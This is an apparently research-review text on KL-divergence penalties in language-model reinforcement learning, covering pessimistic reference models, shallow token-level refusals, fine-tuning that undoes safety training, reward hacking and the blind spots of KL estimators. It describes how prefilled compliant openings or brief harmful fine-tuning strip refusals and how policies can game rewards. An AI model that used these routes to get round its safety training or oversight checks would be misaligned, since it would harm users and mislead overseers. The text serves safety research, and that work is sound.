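The experiment supports part of the theory, because an imitative model assigned enough probability to a simple, unhelpful pattern for reinforcement learning to find and amplify it. But silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward, so the result doesn't test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple. The policies also didn't wait for an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not an explicit Bayesian predictor. The paper describes the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and the systems as too weak to show the full theoretical failure.

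No published follow-up appears to repeat the test with a stronger model. In a discussion of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* on the forum LessWrong, one commenter compared the result to adversarial examples, in which an optimizer finds a tiny change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The commenter suggested also requiring a high-level summary of each output to look normal. But by the data-processing inequality, a summary computed from an output can't have a larger KL divergence than the output. A penalty on summaries would therefore help only if it were stricter than the one on outputs, or if the reference model for summaries were more accurate than the one for text.

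### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

To fix this, the paper proposes replacing the reference model with a pessimistic one. The idea comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator that asks the person it imitates (the demonstrator) for help when its hypotheses disagree.

The imitator ranks its hypotheses about the demonstrator by weight. It keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives:

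$$\nu_\alpha(a \mid h) = \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\alpha} \nu(a \mid h),$$

where $h$ is the history so far and $\mathcal{M}_\alpha$ is the set of remaining hypotheses. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks for help with the leftover probability. If three hypotheses put the probability of proceeding at 0.30, 0.40 and 0.05, and otherwise predict waiting, the imitator proceeds with probability 0.05, waits with probability 0.60 and asks with probability 0.35.

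For the Welsh request, one hypothesis rules out skipping approval and the other rules out asking for it. If the imitator keeps both, it gives each action zero probability and consults the clerk, whose answer eliminates the wrong hypothesis. If $\alpha$ is high enough to exclude the unlikely hypothesis, the imitator asks for approval. In both cases it never skips approval on its own, so a policy that did would have infinite KL divergence from the imitator.

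As long as the true description of the demonstrator remains in the set, the pessimistic imitator never overestimates the demonstrator's probability of taking an action. Smaller probabilities in the denominator make the density ratio larger, so the policy's KL divergence from the imitator is at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator. Any limit on KL divergence from the imitator therefore also holds for the demonstrator. To keep the true description in the set with probability at least $1-\delta$, $\alpha$ must be less than $\delta$ times that description's initial weight. Designers would have to estimate this weight because nobody knows it. For something as complicated as a person, the weight would presumably be tiny, so the set of remaining hypotheses would be large.

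Cohen and colleagues prove that the imitator's probability of asking for help falls over time, in the sense that the sum of its cubes is finite. A probability of $1/\sqrt{t}$ at step $t$ satisfies this condition but still produces about 2,000 questions in the first million steps. In their toy example, the imitator takes over restaurant choices at a travel agency and considers about half a million hypotheses about the demonstrator. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, it asked an average of 487 times per run and never lost a client, though most steps needed no recommendation.

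Restricting the hypotheses to programs that run in linear time makes the imitator computable in principle, but *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* calls the method intractable and reports no experiment with it. A group of separately trained models could stand in for the hypotheses, but the paper expresses reservations about this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

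The unassigned probability also adds up over long outputs. If disagreement among the hypotheses leaves 1% of the probability unassigned at each token, the pessimistic model has a 0.7% chance of completing 500 tokens without asking for help. Any policy that always completes them has a KL divergence of at least 5 nats from the pessimistic model, even if it copies the demonstrator perfectly. A tight KL limit would therefore force the policy to stop and ask for help.

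A similar problem affects a method that people can already run. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models without knowing which are safe. Their algorithm draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average over all the models. After $R$ rejections, the algorithm declines to answer. For any set of unsafe outputs, the chance of producing one is at most $R$ times the average chance among the $s$ safest models.

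Kalai and colleagues tested their algorithm on images from three sources, one of which hid a credit card number in each image. Over 30 prompts, the algorithm never returned an image with a hidden number, while picking a source at random would have done so a third of the time. It declined to answer 37% of the prompts with $R = 1$ and none with $R = 4$. But the two honest sources were the same model. Kalai and colleagues warn that the overlap between separately built language models may shrink exponentially with output length, which would make the algorithm decline most long answers. The algorithm filters outputs and does not train a policy, so these results do not directly test the pessimistic reference model.

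*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concedes that any method that keeps a policy close to what people might do also limits how far it can surpass them. In the LessWrong discussion, one commenter argued that the plan works only until someone wants an AI to do what they couldn't do themselves. Another replied that wherever past rewards are a good guide to new situations, past behavior probably is too. The response was that people can recognize a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have taken the steps that led to it. This seems right for tasks with a checkable result, though a good result does not show that the steps were safe.

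### When the reference model is too certain

A reference model can also give too little probability to actions in unfamiliar situations. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows this in simulated robots. The reference model was a neural network fitted to expert demonstrations. In each situation it gave a normal distribution over movements, with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$. In situations unlike the demonstrations, the variance $\sigma_0^2$ collapsed toward zero, even though the network had no basis for confidence there.

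For a policy with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the divergence is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \ln\frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma} + \frac{\sigma^2 + (\mu-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma_0^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

If the policy and the reference model have the same standard deviation $\sigma_0$, moving the policy's mean by 0.1 adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence when $\sigma_0 = 0.1$ and 50 nats when $\sigma_0 = 0.01$. The penalty's gradient also grows in proportion to $1/\sigma_0^2$. When $\sigma_0$ is small, the penalty therefore pulls the policy strongly toward the reference model's mean, even where that mean is a poor guess.

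Rudner and colleagues confirmed the effect by fixing the reference model's mean, which achieved 60% of the best performance, and varying only its variance between 0.01 and 0.001. With smaller variances, the penalty and gradients exploded and the policy learned slowly or not at all. Even smaller variances caused numerical overflow.

Setting a minimum variance stops the overflow but doesn't restore learning, because the policy needs more freedom away from the demonstrations than near them. A Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows with distance from its data, allows that extra freedom. On a door-opening task, the researchers gave every reference model the same mean and changed only how it estimated variance. Policies using neural-network estimates succeeded at most 20% of the time and then got worse, while the policy using the Gaussian process reached nearly 100%.

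This remedy conflicts with the one for the clerk. The Gaussian process lowers the KL penalty on unfamiliar behavior, which helps a simulated robot explore, but an agent with a flawed reward could exploit the lower penalty. The pessimistic imitator also detects unfamiliar situations, but it asks for help. Which response is better depends on how much damage exploration can do and whether anyone is available to help.

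The robot results don't carry over directly to language models, which choose among a finite set of tokens and whose penalties need not grow with the square of a distance. But a KL penalty can exclude good language-model policies too. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fine-tunes the reward model to give cautious scores. Policies trained on this reward performed better without a KL penalty than with one, despite diverging far from the reference model. With the ordinary reward model, removing the penalty made training vulnerable to reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores without doing what the designers want. Divergence alone cannot distinguish these two outcomes, so dropping the penalty is safe only if the reward model gives low scores to the bad outputs that the policy can reach.

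## Where trained models differ from their reference, token by token

The policy that reverses a decision with the smallest KL divergence from the reference changes only the tokens that affect that decision. Real training may not find that policy, so researchers have compared trained models with their starting points one token at a time. Safety training changes the first few tokens of a reply most. Reinforcement learning on mathematics makes its large changes at a small share of positions scattered through the answer.

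### The opening words of a refusal

The finding about safety training comes from *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), which compared two open base models, Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with the chat versions that their developers trained to refuse harmful requests. The test set, HEx-PHI, contains 330 harmful instructions, and GPT-4 judged whether each reply was harmful.

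The chat models' refusals hardly vary at the start. Llama's chat version opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of its replies, and Gemma's opened with "I am unable" in 96.7%. To find out how much these openings matter, the researchers started the base models' replies with the first words of a refusal and let the models continue.

| Start of the reply | Harmful replies, Llama-2-7B base | Harmful replies, Gemma-7B base |
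|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the model | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| "I apologize" | 14.4% | 14.1% |
| "I am unable" | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| "I apologize, but I cannot" | 2.1% | 1.0% |

The chat models, choosing their own openings, gave harmful replies 0% and 2.1% of the time. So five opening words made the base models almost as safe on this test as their chat versions. Base models learn from ordinary text, in which people who decline a request rarely go on to fulfill it. A policy could therefore get most of the measured safety by changing how replies begin and leaving the rest to the base model, much like the lowest-KL policy for a two-outcome change.

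Qi and colleagues then looked for signs that safety training had taken this shortcut. They generated a harmful answer to each instruction with a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that no longer refused. At every position in these answers, they computed the KL divergence of the chat model's next-token distribution from the base model's. In both model families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. They conclude that safety training uses most of its KL "budget" on those tokens.

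The measurement doesn't quite establish that, because by the chain rule, the KL divergence over whole outputs averages over text that the policy itself writes, and the chat models almost never write these harmful answers. The curve does show that safety training changed the models' behavior little once a reply has begun to comply. This leaves a general weakness, because if anything gets a reply past the point where the refusal normally starts, the chat model continues much as the base model would.

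### Why training changes the opening most

Ordinary safety training provides little signal for changing a model's behavior later in a reply. As Qi and colleagues point out, people who write example refusals don't begin them with harmful content. In RLHF, the reward applies to the model's own replies, and once nearly all of these open with a refusal, training rarely samples replies that open any other way.

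The KL penalty weights each token's divergence by how often the policy reaches that point. Like the reward, it therefore has little influence on what the policy does after an opening the policy almost never produces.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai et al., 2026) gives another reason, based on gradients. A model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. When training raises the log-probability of a token that has probability $p$, the gradient on that token's logit is $1-p$, which is 0.9 at $p = 0.1$ and 0.01 at $p = 0.99$. If the base model already predicts the rest of a refusal with near certainty from the first few words, the later words contribute almost nothing to the update.

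Lyu and colleagues call this tendency to continue in the same vein autoregressive consistency. In their idealized definition, for any small number $\epsilon$ there is a position after which the base model gives every next token of the response a probability above $1-\epsilon$. Their proof then has three steps:

1. Near certainty makes the token probabilities insensitive to the logits. The squared size of the matrix of derivatives is below $2\epsilon$.
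2. If the logits' sensitivity to the model's parameters is bounded, the parameter gradient from late positions is also small. This holds for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model.
3. A small update leaves the late tokens almost as certain as before, so the argument applies again at the next step. With a learning rate low enough for the number of steps, the late distributions stay close to the base model's throughout training.

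The evidence for the assumption is weaker than the proof requires. Lyu and colleagues measured the probabilities that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to the tokens in refusals and harmful answers to 256 instructions. The probabilities rose sharply after the first positions, then leveled off well below 1. The researchers argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text and that the result supports a weaker version of the assumption. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the logit is still 0.5, so the effect should weaken later updates without eliminating them.

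The proof does not cover reinforcement learning. But policy-gradient methods such as GRPO also use the gradient of each sampled token's log-probability, so nearly certain tokens should contribute little there too.

### A tighter constraint on the first five tokens

If safety training depends on a few tokens, later training can undo it by changing those tokens. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama's chat version on 100 harmful examples, and its rate of harmful replies rose from 1.5% to 87.9% in six gradient steps. They measured per-token divergence from the original chat model, averaged over the fine-tuned model's own replies as the chain rule requires. Divergence was again largest at the early tokens.

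They then designed a fine-tuning loss that constrains each position separately. For a training response $y$ it is

$$-\sum_t \frac{2}{\beta_t}\,\ln \sigma\!\left(\beta_t \ln\frac{\pi(y_t\mid y_{<t})}{\pi_0(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original chat model and $\beta_t$ sets the strength of the constraint at position $t$. Qi and colleagues show that the loss can also be derived from reinforcement learning with a separate KL coefficient for each position.

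The gradient makes the effect easier to see. It equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient at each token multiplied by

$$w_t = \frac{2}{1+r_t^{\,\beta_t}},$$

where $r_t$ is how many times more likely the token has become. At the start $r_t = 1$, so $w_t = 1$ and training proceeds normally. As the token becomes more likely, the weight falls, and it falls faster when $\beta_t$ is large. The experiments used $\beta_t = 0.5$ for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. Once training has made a token ten times more likely, its weight is 0.48 in the first position, 0.02 in the next four and 0.89 after that. Learning nearly stops at tokens two to five while later tokens continue to change.

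The table shows results for Llama's chat version, which gave harmful replies 1.5% of the time before any fine-tuning. The task score measures word overlap for the summaries and database queries, and accuracy for the mathematics.

| Fine-tuning data | Harmful replies, ordinary loss | Harmful replies, constrained loss | Task score, ordinary loss | Task score, constrained loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
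| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

Even fine-tuning on harmless data weakened Llama's refusals, and the constraint prevented most of this. The constraint reduced accuracy most in mathematics. Accuracy there was 25.5% before fine-tuning, so the constraint removed about a quarter of the gain. Gemma lost no mathematical accuracy under the constraint, but harmless data had barely weakened its refusals without the constraint.

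Using five tokens works because these two chat models put their refusals at the start. If a model reasons at length before answering, the tokens that determine whether it refuses may come much later, where this loss barely constrains them.

### Spreading the change, or moving it

Another remedy is to make safety training alter more of the reply. Qi and colleagues used 256 harmful requests to train Llama's chat version to refuse even after it had begun a harmful answer. Half the time, the training reply opened with 1 to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before the refusal. The trained model diverged much more from the base model at later positions. When a reply had already begun to comply, the rate of harmful completions dropped from 42–57% to 3–5%. The model's win rate for general helpfulness against a fixed older model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%.

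Lyu and colleagues found that this remedy can fail when something disrupts a refusal partway through. In tests of this kind, a model trained to recover only from bad openings produced harmful replies 18% to 34% of the time. Their own method considers 32 positions along each refusal, finds the one where the model most favors a harmful continuation over a return to refusing, and trains the model to recover from there. That reduced the rate to between 3% and 6%. A pivotal decision can therefore occur in the middle of a reply, even when a model's first words usually determine whether it refuses.

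*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) spreads safety training across a model's chain of reasoning. A short supervised stage teaches the model to assess a request before answering it. GRPO then rewards reasoning that identifies the risk, an absence of harmful content, agreement between the reasoning and the answer, and a useful answer. For the smaller models, the KL coefficient was 0.001. Sun and colleagues report that the trained model's divergence from its base stays high throughout responses to safety prompts and low on general tasks.

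However, high divergence at every position may not mean deeper safety. The supervised stage teaches a new format for reasoning about harmful requests, and a change in format or wording raises divergence just as a change in judgment does. The retraining experiments by Qi and by Lyu are more informative because they tested whether the model recovered after a reply had gone wrong.

*SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the decision to comply or refuse concentrated, but moves it into a label that a program can check. The model writes a line about the user's intent, then the label, "comply" or "refuse", and then its reply. Because each training conversation is known to be harmful or benign, a program can reward the correct label, provided a reply follows. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B this way with GRPO and a KL coefficient of 0.001.

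They tested the label's influence by overwriting it in 104 held-out conversations and letting the model write only the reply. When the label was "refuse", even untrained models that had only been given the format as an instruction replied safely every time. When it was "comply", safety fell sharply in those untrained models and stayed much higher in the trained ones. The label is therefore a pivotal decision, but training also changed how the models reply after a given label.

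Random sampling showed the same pattern without any overwriting. When the untrained Llama model happened to write "comply" in response to a harmful request, the judge rated the reply harmful about two-thirds of the time, compared with almost never when the model wrote "refuse". In another comparison, training only on the tokens up to the label preserved the model's robustness but made it refuse somewhat more harmless requests.

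Ma and colleagues also plotted the KL divergence between the trained and untrained versions of the model by token position. It was spread over the assessment, peaked around the label's usual position and then faded. But they computed it on replies from the original model, which contain no label, and took the label's usual position from other outputs. The peak therefore matches the label only by token count, and the overwriting test is much better evidence that the label matters.

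### Mathematical reasoning: small changes that add up

Reinforcement learning on mathematics produces a different pattern. *Sparse but Critical* examined two models trained from Qwen2.5-32B, using their own answers to problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. Divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions for the model trained with DAPO, and at more than 98% for the one trained with SimpleRL, a GRPO-based recipe with tighter limits on updates.

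The two recipes used different training data, so the gap between 83% and 98% has more than one possible cause. In a controlled comparison on a smaller model, a tighter limit on how far one update could raise a token's probability also made the changes sparser, but the largest changes grew. Supervised fine-tuning of the same 32B base model changed far more positions than DAPO did, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes.

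These figures use Jensen–Shannon divergence, which averages the KL divergences of two distributions from their midpoint. It never exceeds $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so it cannot show how many nats of KL a large change adds. It also makes small changes look smaller, because for two similar distributions it is about a quarter of the KL divergence. The drift between synonyms that added 0.01 nats of KL per token has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.0025, but over thousands of tokens, shifts like this could make up much of the total KL. The sparsity result therefore locates the large changes but does not establish that they account for most of the total KL.

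To find out whether the large changes matter, the Qwen Pilot Team swapped tokens between the models. In one test, the base model wrote the answer, except that the trained model chose the token wherever their distributions differed by more than a threshold. The base model then continued from that token. The other test reversed the roles. The team could also cap the number of swaps, after which the model writing the answer finished alone.

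| Trained model | Whose tokens went into whose answers | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy without swaps | Accuracy with swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Trained into base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | Over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base into trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | Under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Trained into base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | Over 44% |
| DAPO | Base into trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | Under 8.5% |

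The counts exclude swaps in which both models chose the same token. The two directions were tested in separate experiments on different answers, so the 29 reversals don't each undo one of the 38 insertions.

This result follows partly from the design, since a combination that uses the trained model's token wherever the two models clearly disagree is bound to resemble the trained model. The experiment also shows that such disagreements are few, and that the many slight differences left in place hardly affect accuracy. On the following year's competition, 13 swaps raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly above the SimpleRL model's 12.7%.

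No single token accounted for the gain. Accuracy rose steadily with each additional swap and fell almost as steadily when tokens were swapped in the other direction. The replaced tokens often looked interchangeable to a human reader, yet they led to different reasoning. With refusals, by contrast, one label or opening phrase can determine whether the model refuses.

Neither a token's position nor the token itself reliably identifies the important tokens. On average, divergence was highest near the start of an answer and rose slightly at the end, but individual answers had large changes throughout. The word "the" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, even though most of its occurrences had hardly changed. A constraint on the first five tokens, like the one for refusals, would not constrain most of these choices.

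The base model was already confident at most unchanged positions, which fits the argument that near-certain tokens receive small gradients. But DAPO also overrode some confident predictions. During a DAPO run on a 7B model, the largest divergences grew faster than the rest, so the changes became more concentrated.

The trained model's most likely token at high-divergence positions was usually one the base model already ranked highly. It was among the base model's top three more than 80% of the time under DAPO and more than 90% under SimpleRL. About 30% of these tokens were already the base model's most likely token, but with a different probability. Only about 5% under DAPO, and almost none under SimpleRL, had a base-model probability below 1%.

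Each change of this kind adds little KL, but many of them together add a lot. Raising a token from 30% to 90% adds at least 0.79 nats at that position, so 38 such changes in an answer would add about 30 nats. Turning 99% refusal into 99% compliance needs only 4.5 nats. A KL limit loose enough to allow such a gain in mathematics would therefore easily allow the model to reverse a refusal on another prompt.

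By contrast, *Rebellious Student* (May 2026) promotes tokens to which the base model gave very low probability. Each of these changes requires more KL because the tokens start out rarer. *Sparse but Critical* also cautions that rare promotions may have a disproportionate effect, because the stronger DAPO model made more of them. But the DAPO model differed from the SimpleRL model in many other ways, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of these promotions.

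The Qwen Pilot Team tried to exploit the sparsity in training, with inconclusive results. Giving extra weight to the tokens whose probabilities were changing most raised average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks from 42.5% to 45.1%, but giving extra weight to those changing least raised it to 44.9%. The gain therefore doesn't depend on concentrating the updates where the model is already changing.

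### From mathematics to refusals

None of these studies measured whether a model trained on mathematics or code would lose its refusals through equally few token changes. The refusal measurements come from models trained on safety data or with supervised fine-tuning, and the swapping experiments cover only reinforcement learning on mathematics.

The closest evidence comes from fine-tuning Llama's chat version on dialogue summaries. Training on this harmless data raised the rate of harmful replies from 1.5% to 23.4%, but tightly constraining the first five tokens held the rate to 3.2%. If the damage had come mainly through later tokens, that constraint should have helped much less. However, this was supervised fine-tuning, which changes many more token positions than reinforcement learning does. The same data barely affected Gemma, whose rate went from 1.8% to 2.0%.

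Reinforcement learning might affect refusals differently from mathematical answers. On a mathematics problem, the reward favors tokens that lead to correct solutions. On a harmful request that never appears in training, any change is a side effect of updates made for other prompts, and no reward determines which tokens change. The side effects could be concentrated in the opening words, spread thinly over the reply, or too small to matter. In a reasoning model, they could also alter the decision about whether to refuse during a long chain of thought, before the reply begins.

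Existing methods could test whether reinforcement learning on mathematics weakens a model's refusals by changing only a few tokens. Researchers could have the trained model respond to harmful requests and measure its KL divergence from the earlier model at each token. Where refusals had weakened, they could restore the earlier model's choices at the most divergent positions. If restoring a handful of tokens brought the refusals back, the damage would be as sparse as the gains in mathematics.

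## What a KL limit guarantees about a safety behavior

A KL limit caps how often a safety behavior can fail, whichever tokens the policy changes. The cap depends on the size of the limit and how often the reference model fails. It applies only to the prompts on which training measures the divergence.

### The highest failure rate a limit allows

Let $p$ be the reference model's failure rate on a prompt, for instance the share of its replies that comply with a dangerous request, and let $D$ be the KL limit. The two-outcome formula $d(q\,\|\,p)$ gives the minimum divergence needed to move that rate to $q$. Solving it for $q$ gives the highest failure rate possible within the limit:

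$$q_{\max} = \max\{\,q : d(q\,\|\,p) \le D\,\}.$$

The maximum failure rate has no closed form, but it is quick to compute numerically. With $p$ = 0.1% and $D$ = 0.1 nats, the policy can fail at most 3.7% of the time.

A better-known bound, Pinsker's inequality, limits the change in any event's probability to $\sqrt{D/2}$. Because this bound does not depend on $p$, it is simpler but much looser.

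| KL limit (nats) | Reference fails 1% of the time | Reference fails 0.1% | Reference fails one time in a million | Pinsker's bound when the reference fails 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.7% | 0.8% | 0.16% | 7.2% |
| 0.1 | 8.1% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 22% |
| 1 | 36% | 22% | 9.5% | 71% |
| 3 | 77% | 53% | 26% | None |
| 7 | 100% | 100% | 56% | None |

Once $D$ reaches $\ln(1/p)$, the limit guarantees nothing, because even a policy that always fails satisfies it. For a reference model that fails 0.1% of the time, that happens at 6.9 nats. The KL divergence alone cannot justify lower values for the other figures in the first three columns, because the policy that reweights failing and safe replies reaches each of them exactly.

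Tightening the KL limit lowers the cap on the failure rate more than improving the reference model does. With a limit of 0.1 nats, using a reference model that fails a thousand times less often lowers the cap only from 3.7% to 1.2%. Keeping the original reference model and tightening the limit to 0.01 nats lowers the cap to 0.8%.

Developers also have to estimate $p$. If they sample 1,024 replies from the reference model and see no failures, they can be 95% confident only that it fails less than 0.29% of the time. If it fails at that rate, a KL limit of 0.1 nats caps the trained model's failure rate at 5.1%.

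### Averaging over prompts

Training usually penalizes the divergence averaged over prompts, so a policy can diverge a lot on a few prompts and still have a low average. If a fraction $f$ of prompts is sensitive and the policy matches the reference model on the rest, an average limit of $D$ allows an average of $D/f$ on the sensitive prompts. With $D$ = 0.1 nats and $f$ = 1%, that is 10 nats, more than the 6.9 needed to turn a 0.1% failure rate into certain failure. Failing on every sensitive prompt would add only 0.069 nats to the overall average. To cap failures on those prompts at 3.7%, the overall limit would have to be 0.001 nats.

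The bound does hold for the failure rate over all prompts together, but it gives little assurance about the sensitive ones. If 1% of prompts are sensitive, and the reference model fails on 0.1% of those and no others, its overall failure rate is one in 100,000. A limit of 0.1 nats allows the policy an overall rate of 1.6%, so the policy could fail on every sensitive prompt.

In *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) deliberately use an average KL limit to model later fine-tuning. This lets a model change a great deal on the new task's prompts while staying close to the original model on average. However, the limit doesn't confine large changes to those prompts.

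Prompts that never appear in training add nothing to the KL penalty. If a model is trained only on mathematics problems, the penalty doesn't measure changes in how it responds to dangerous requests, so any protection of its safety behavior on those requests has to come from how the model generalizes.

The same goes for the context around a prompt. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3 models with thinking mode off and on. The weights were the same in both modes, so any divergence between them measured in a fixed mode would be zero. But turning thinking on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes, from 31.7% to 40.8% for the 1.7B model and from 18.3% to 20.0% for the 8B model. $p$ therefore has to be measured separately in each mode.

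In another experiment, Latif and colleagues trained a model with a safety system prompt and tested it without one, since users of an open model may not include it. A KL penalty computed with the system prompt present would not limit how far the model diverges from the reference model when the prompt is absent.

### What training software measures

The bound uses the divergence of whole replies, which training software can only estimate. Let $\ell$ be the log of the density ratio at a sampled token. The common estimators, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) defines them, are

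$$k_1 = \ell, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\ell^2, \qquad k_3 = \ell + e^{-\ell} - 1.$$

Suppose training raises the probability of opening with "Sure" from 1% to 50%, and the only other opening is "Sorry". The true KL divergence is then 1.61 nats.

| Estimator | When the policy draws "Sure" | When it draws "Sorry" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 3.91 | −0.68 | 1.61 |
| k2 | 7.65 | 0.23 | 3.94 |
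| k3 | 2.93 | 0.30 | 1.61 |

Of the three estimators, k2 is the only one whose average does not equal the KL divergence, but it is also the only one that gives the right gradient for the divergence at each token when used in the training loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* therefore combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. These results assume that the samples come from the current policy. Shah and colleagues note that every configuration they studied is biased when the samples come from an older version of the policy.

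The k3 estimator of KL divergence is right on average but can still be far too low in most batches. Suppose the reference model opens 5% of its replies to risky tasks by asking for confirmation, and training cuts this to 0.01%. The true divergence is 0.051 nats, but k3 is only 0.0013 on replies that open any other way. The remaining 0.049 of its average comes from the rare replies that still ask, where k3 is 493. A batch of 1,024 replies has about a 10% chance of containing one of these, so about nine batches in ten give an estimate about 40 times too low. k1 does better here because it is 0.051 on the usual openings.

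When the policy gains a rare behavior, the k1 and k3 estimators usually miss it. If training raises the probability of a harmful opening from one in a billion to one in 10,000, about 90% of batches contain no example, and in those batches both estimates are practically zero.

*Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) shows that the simple sampled estimate has high variance and can be negative. The paper's alternative averages exactly over all possible next tokens at each position, instead of using only the token the policy sampled. This would detect both changes in opening, whether or not the policy sampled them. It would still miss a change that follows rare earlier text if the policy never generated that text, because it computes the divergence only after text the policy has sampled.

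How software averages over tokens also matters. Suppose a batch holds a 100-token reply with a reversed refusal, which contributes 4.5 nats, and an 8,000-token chain of reasoning with 0.001 nats at each token, which contributes 8 nats in total.

- The average per reply is 6.25 nats. This is the number that belongs in the bound.
- GRPO's usual formula divides each reply's total by its length before averaging, which gives 0.023.
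- Dividing the batch's total by its number of tokens gives 0.0015.

GRPO also divides the reward term by length, so these choices don't necessarily weaken the penalty relative to the reward. But putting 0.0015 into the bound would give a reassuring but meaningless result.

### Safety after training with a small penalty

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) provide the main evidence that reinforcement learning preserves refusals, in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*. They compared Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR on mathematics or code, using five sets of harmful prompts and a classifier that labeled each reply as harmful or not. In their own training runs, the KL coefficient was 0.0001 for the 7B models and 0.001 for the 32B model. On average, RLVR lowered the rate of harmful replies by 3.2 percentage points. Two models trained by supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning gave harmful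 replies at a rate 24.8 points higher than the model they both started from.

The average conceals a split. The table gives the rates on the largest of the five sets, with 1,000 prompts.

| Starting model | Further training | Harmful replies before | Harmful replies after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6% | 38.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6% | 52.6% |
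| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on mathematics | 26.1% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.3% | 14.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 14.3% | 17.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on mathematics | 9.9% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (OpenThinker) | 9.9% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised fine-tuning (s1.1) | 9.9% | 50.3% |

Weighting all five sets by their number of prompts reproduces the published averages almost exactly and shows that the whole improvement comes from the two runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model complied with most harmful requests before training, so training had little room to make it less safe. Across the other four RLVR runs, the compliance rate rose by about 2.4 points. The 32B model's rate rose by nearly four standard errors on the largest set but hardly changed on the smaller ones.

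A rise of 2.4 points is still only about a tenth of the rise caused by supervised fine-tuning. But the RLVR model also learned less. The 32B RLVR run raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the two supervised models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. A model that has changed less at its task might well have changed less at everything else. Cho and colleagues don't vary the KL coefficient or report the divergence, so their experiment can't show how much the penalty contributed.

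They also argue from theory that, at the optimum of the KL-regularized objective, safety on a prompt changes only if safe and unsafe lines of reasoning differ in how well they earn the reward. If success and safety are statistically independent, the safety failure rate does not change, whatever the value of $\beta$. This is correct for the ideal optimum, which treats each prompt separately, but it leaves out the effects that updates for mathematics problems can have on refusals.

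For cases without independence, Cho and colleagues bound the change in safety by the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared difference between the density ratio and 1 under the reference model. This bound is far too loose for rare failures. If a policy raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 3.7%, the bound is 1.15, even though a probability can't change by more than 1. The bound is loose because the proof replaces the variance of the safety score with 1. Keeping the true variance would make it exact in this example.

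Results are less uniform for the released checkpoints of OLMo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. Latif and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers gave real help with harmful requests from the SORRY-Bench benchmark. The 7B base model gave such help 39.0% of the time. Among versions trained directly from it by reinforcement learning, the rate ranged from 10.3% for instruction following to 55.7% for general chat, with mathematics at 35.1%. On a second benchmark, the mathematics version was slightly worse than the base model, at 39.2% against 35.4%. These versions differ in data and objectives, so comparing them doesn't isolate any effect of the KL penalty, but the results do show that reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve safety.

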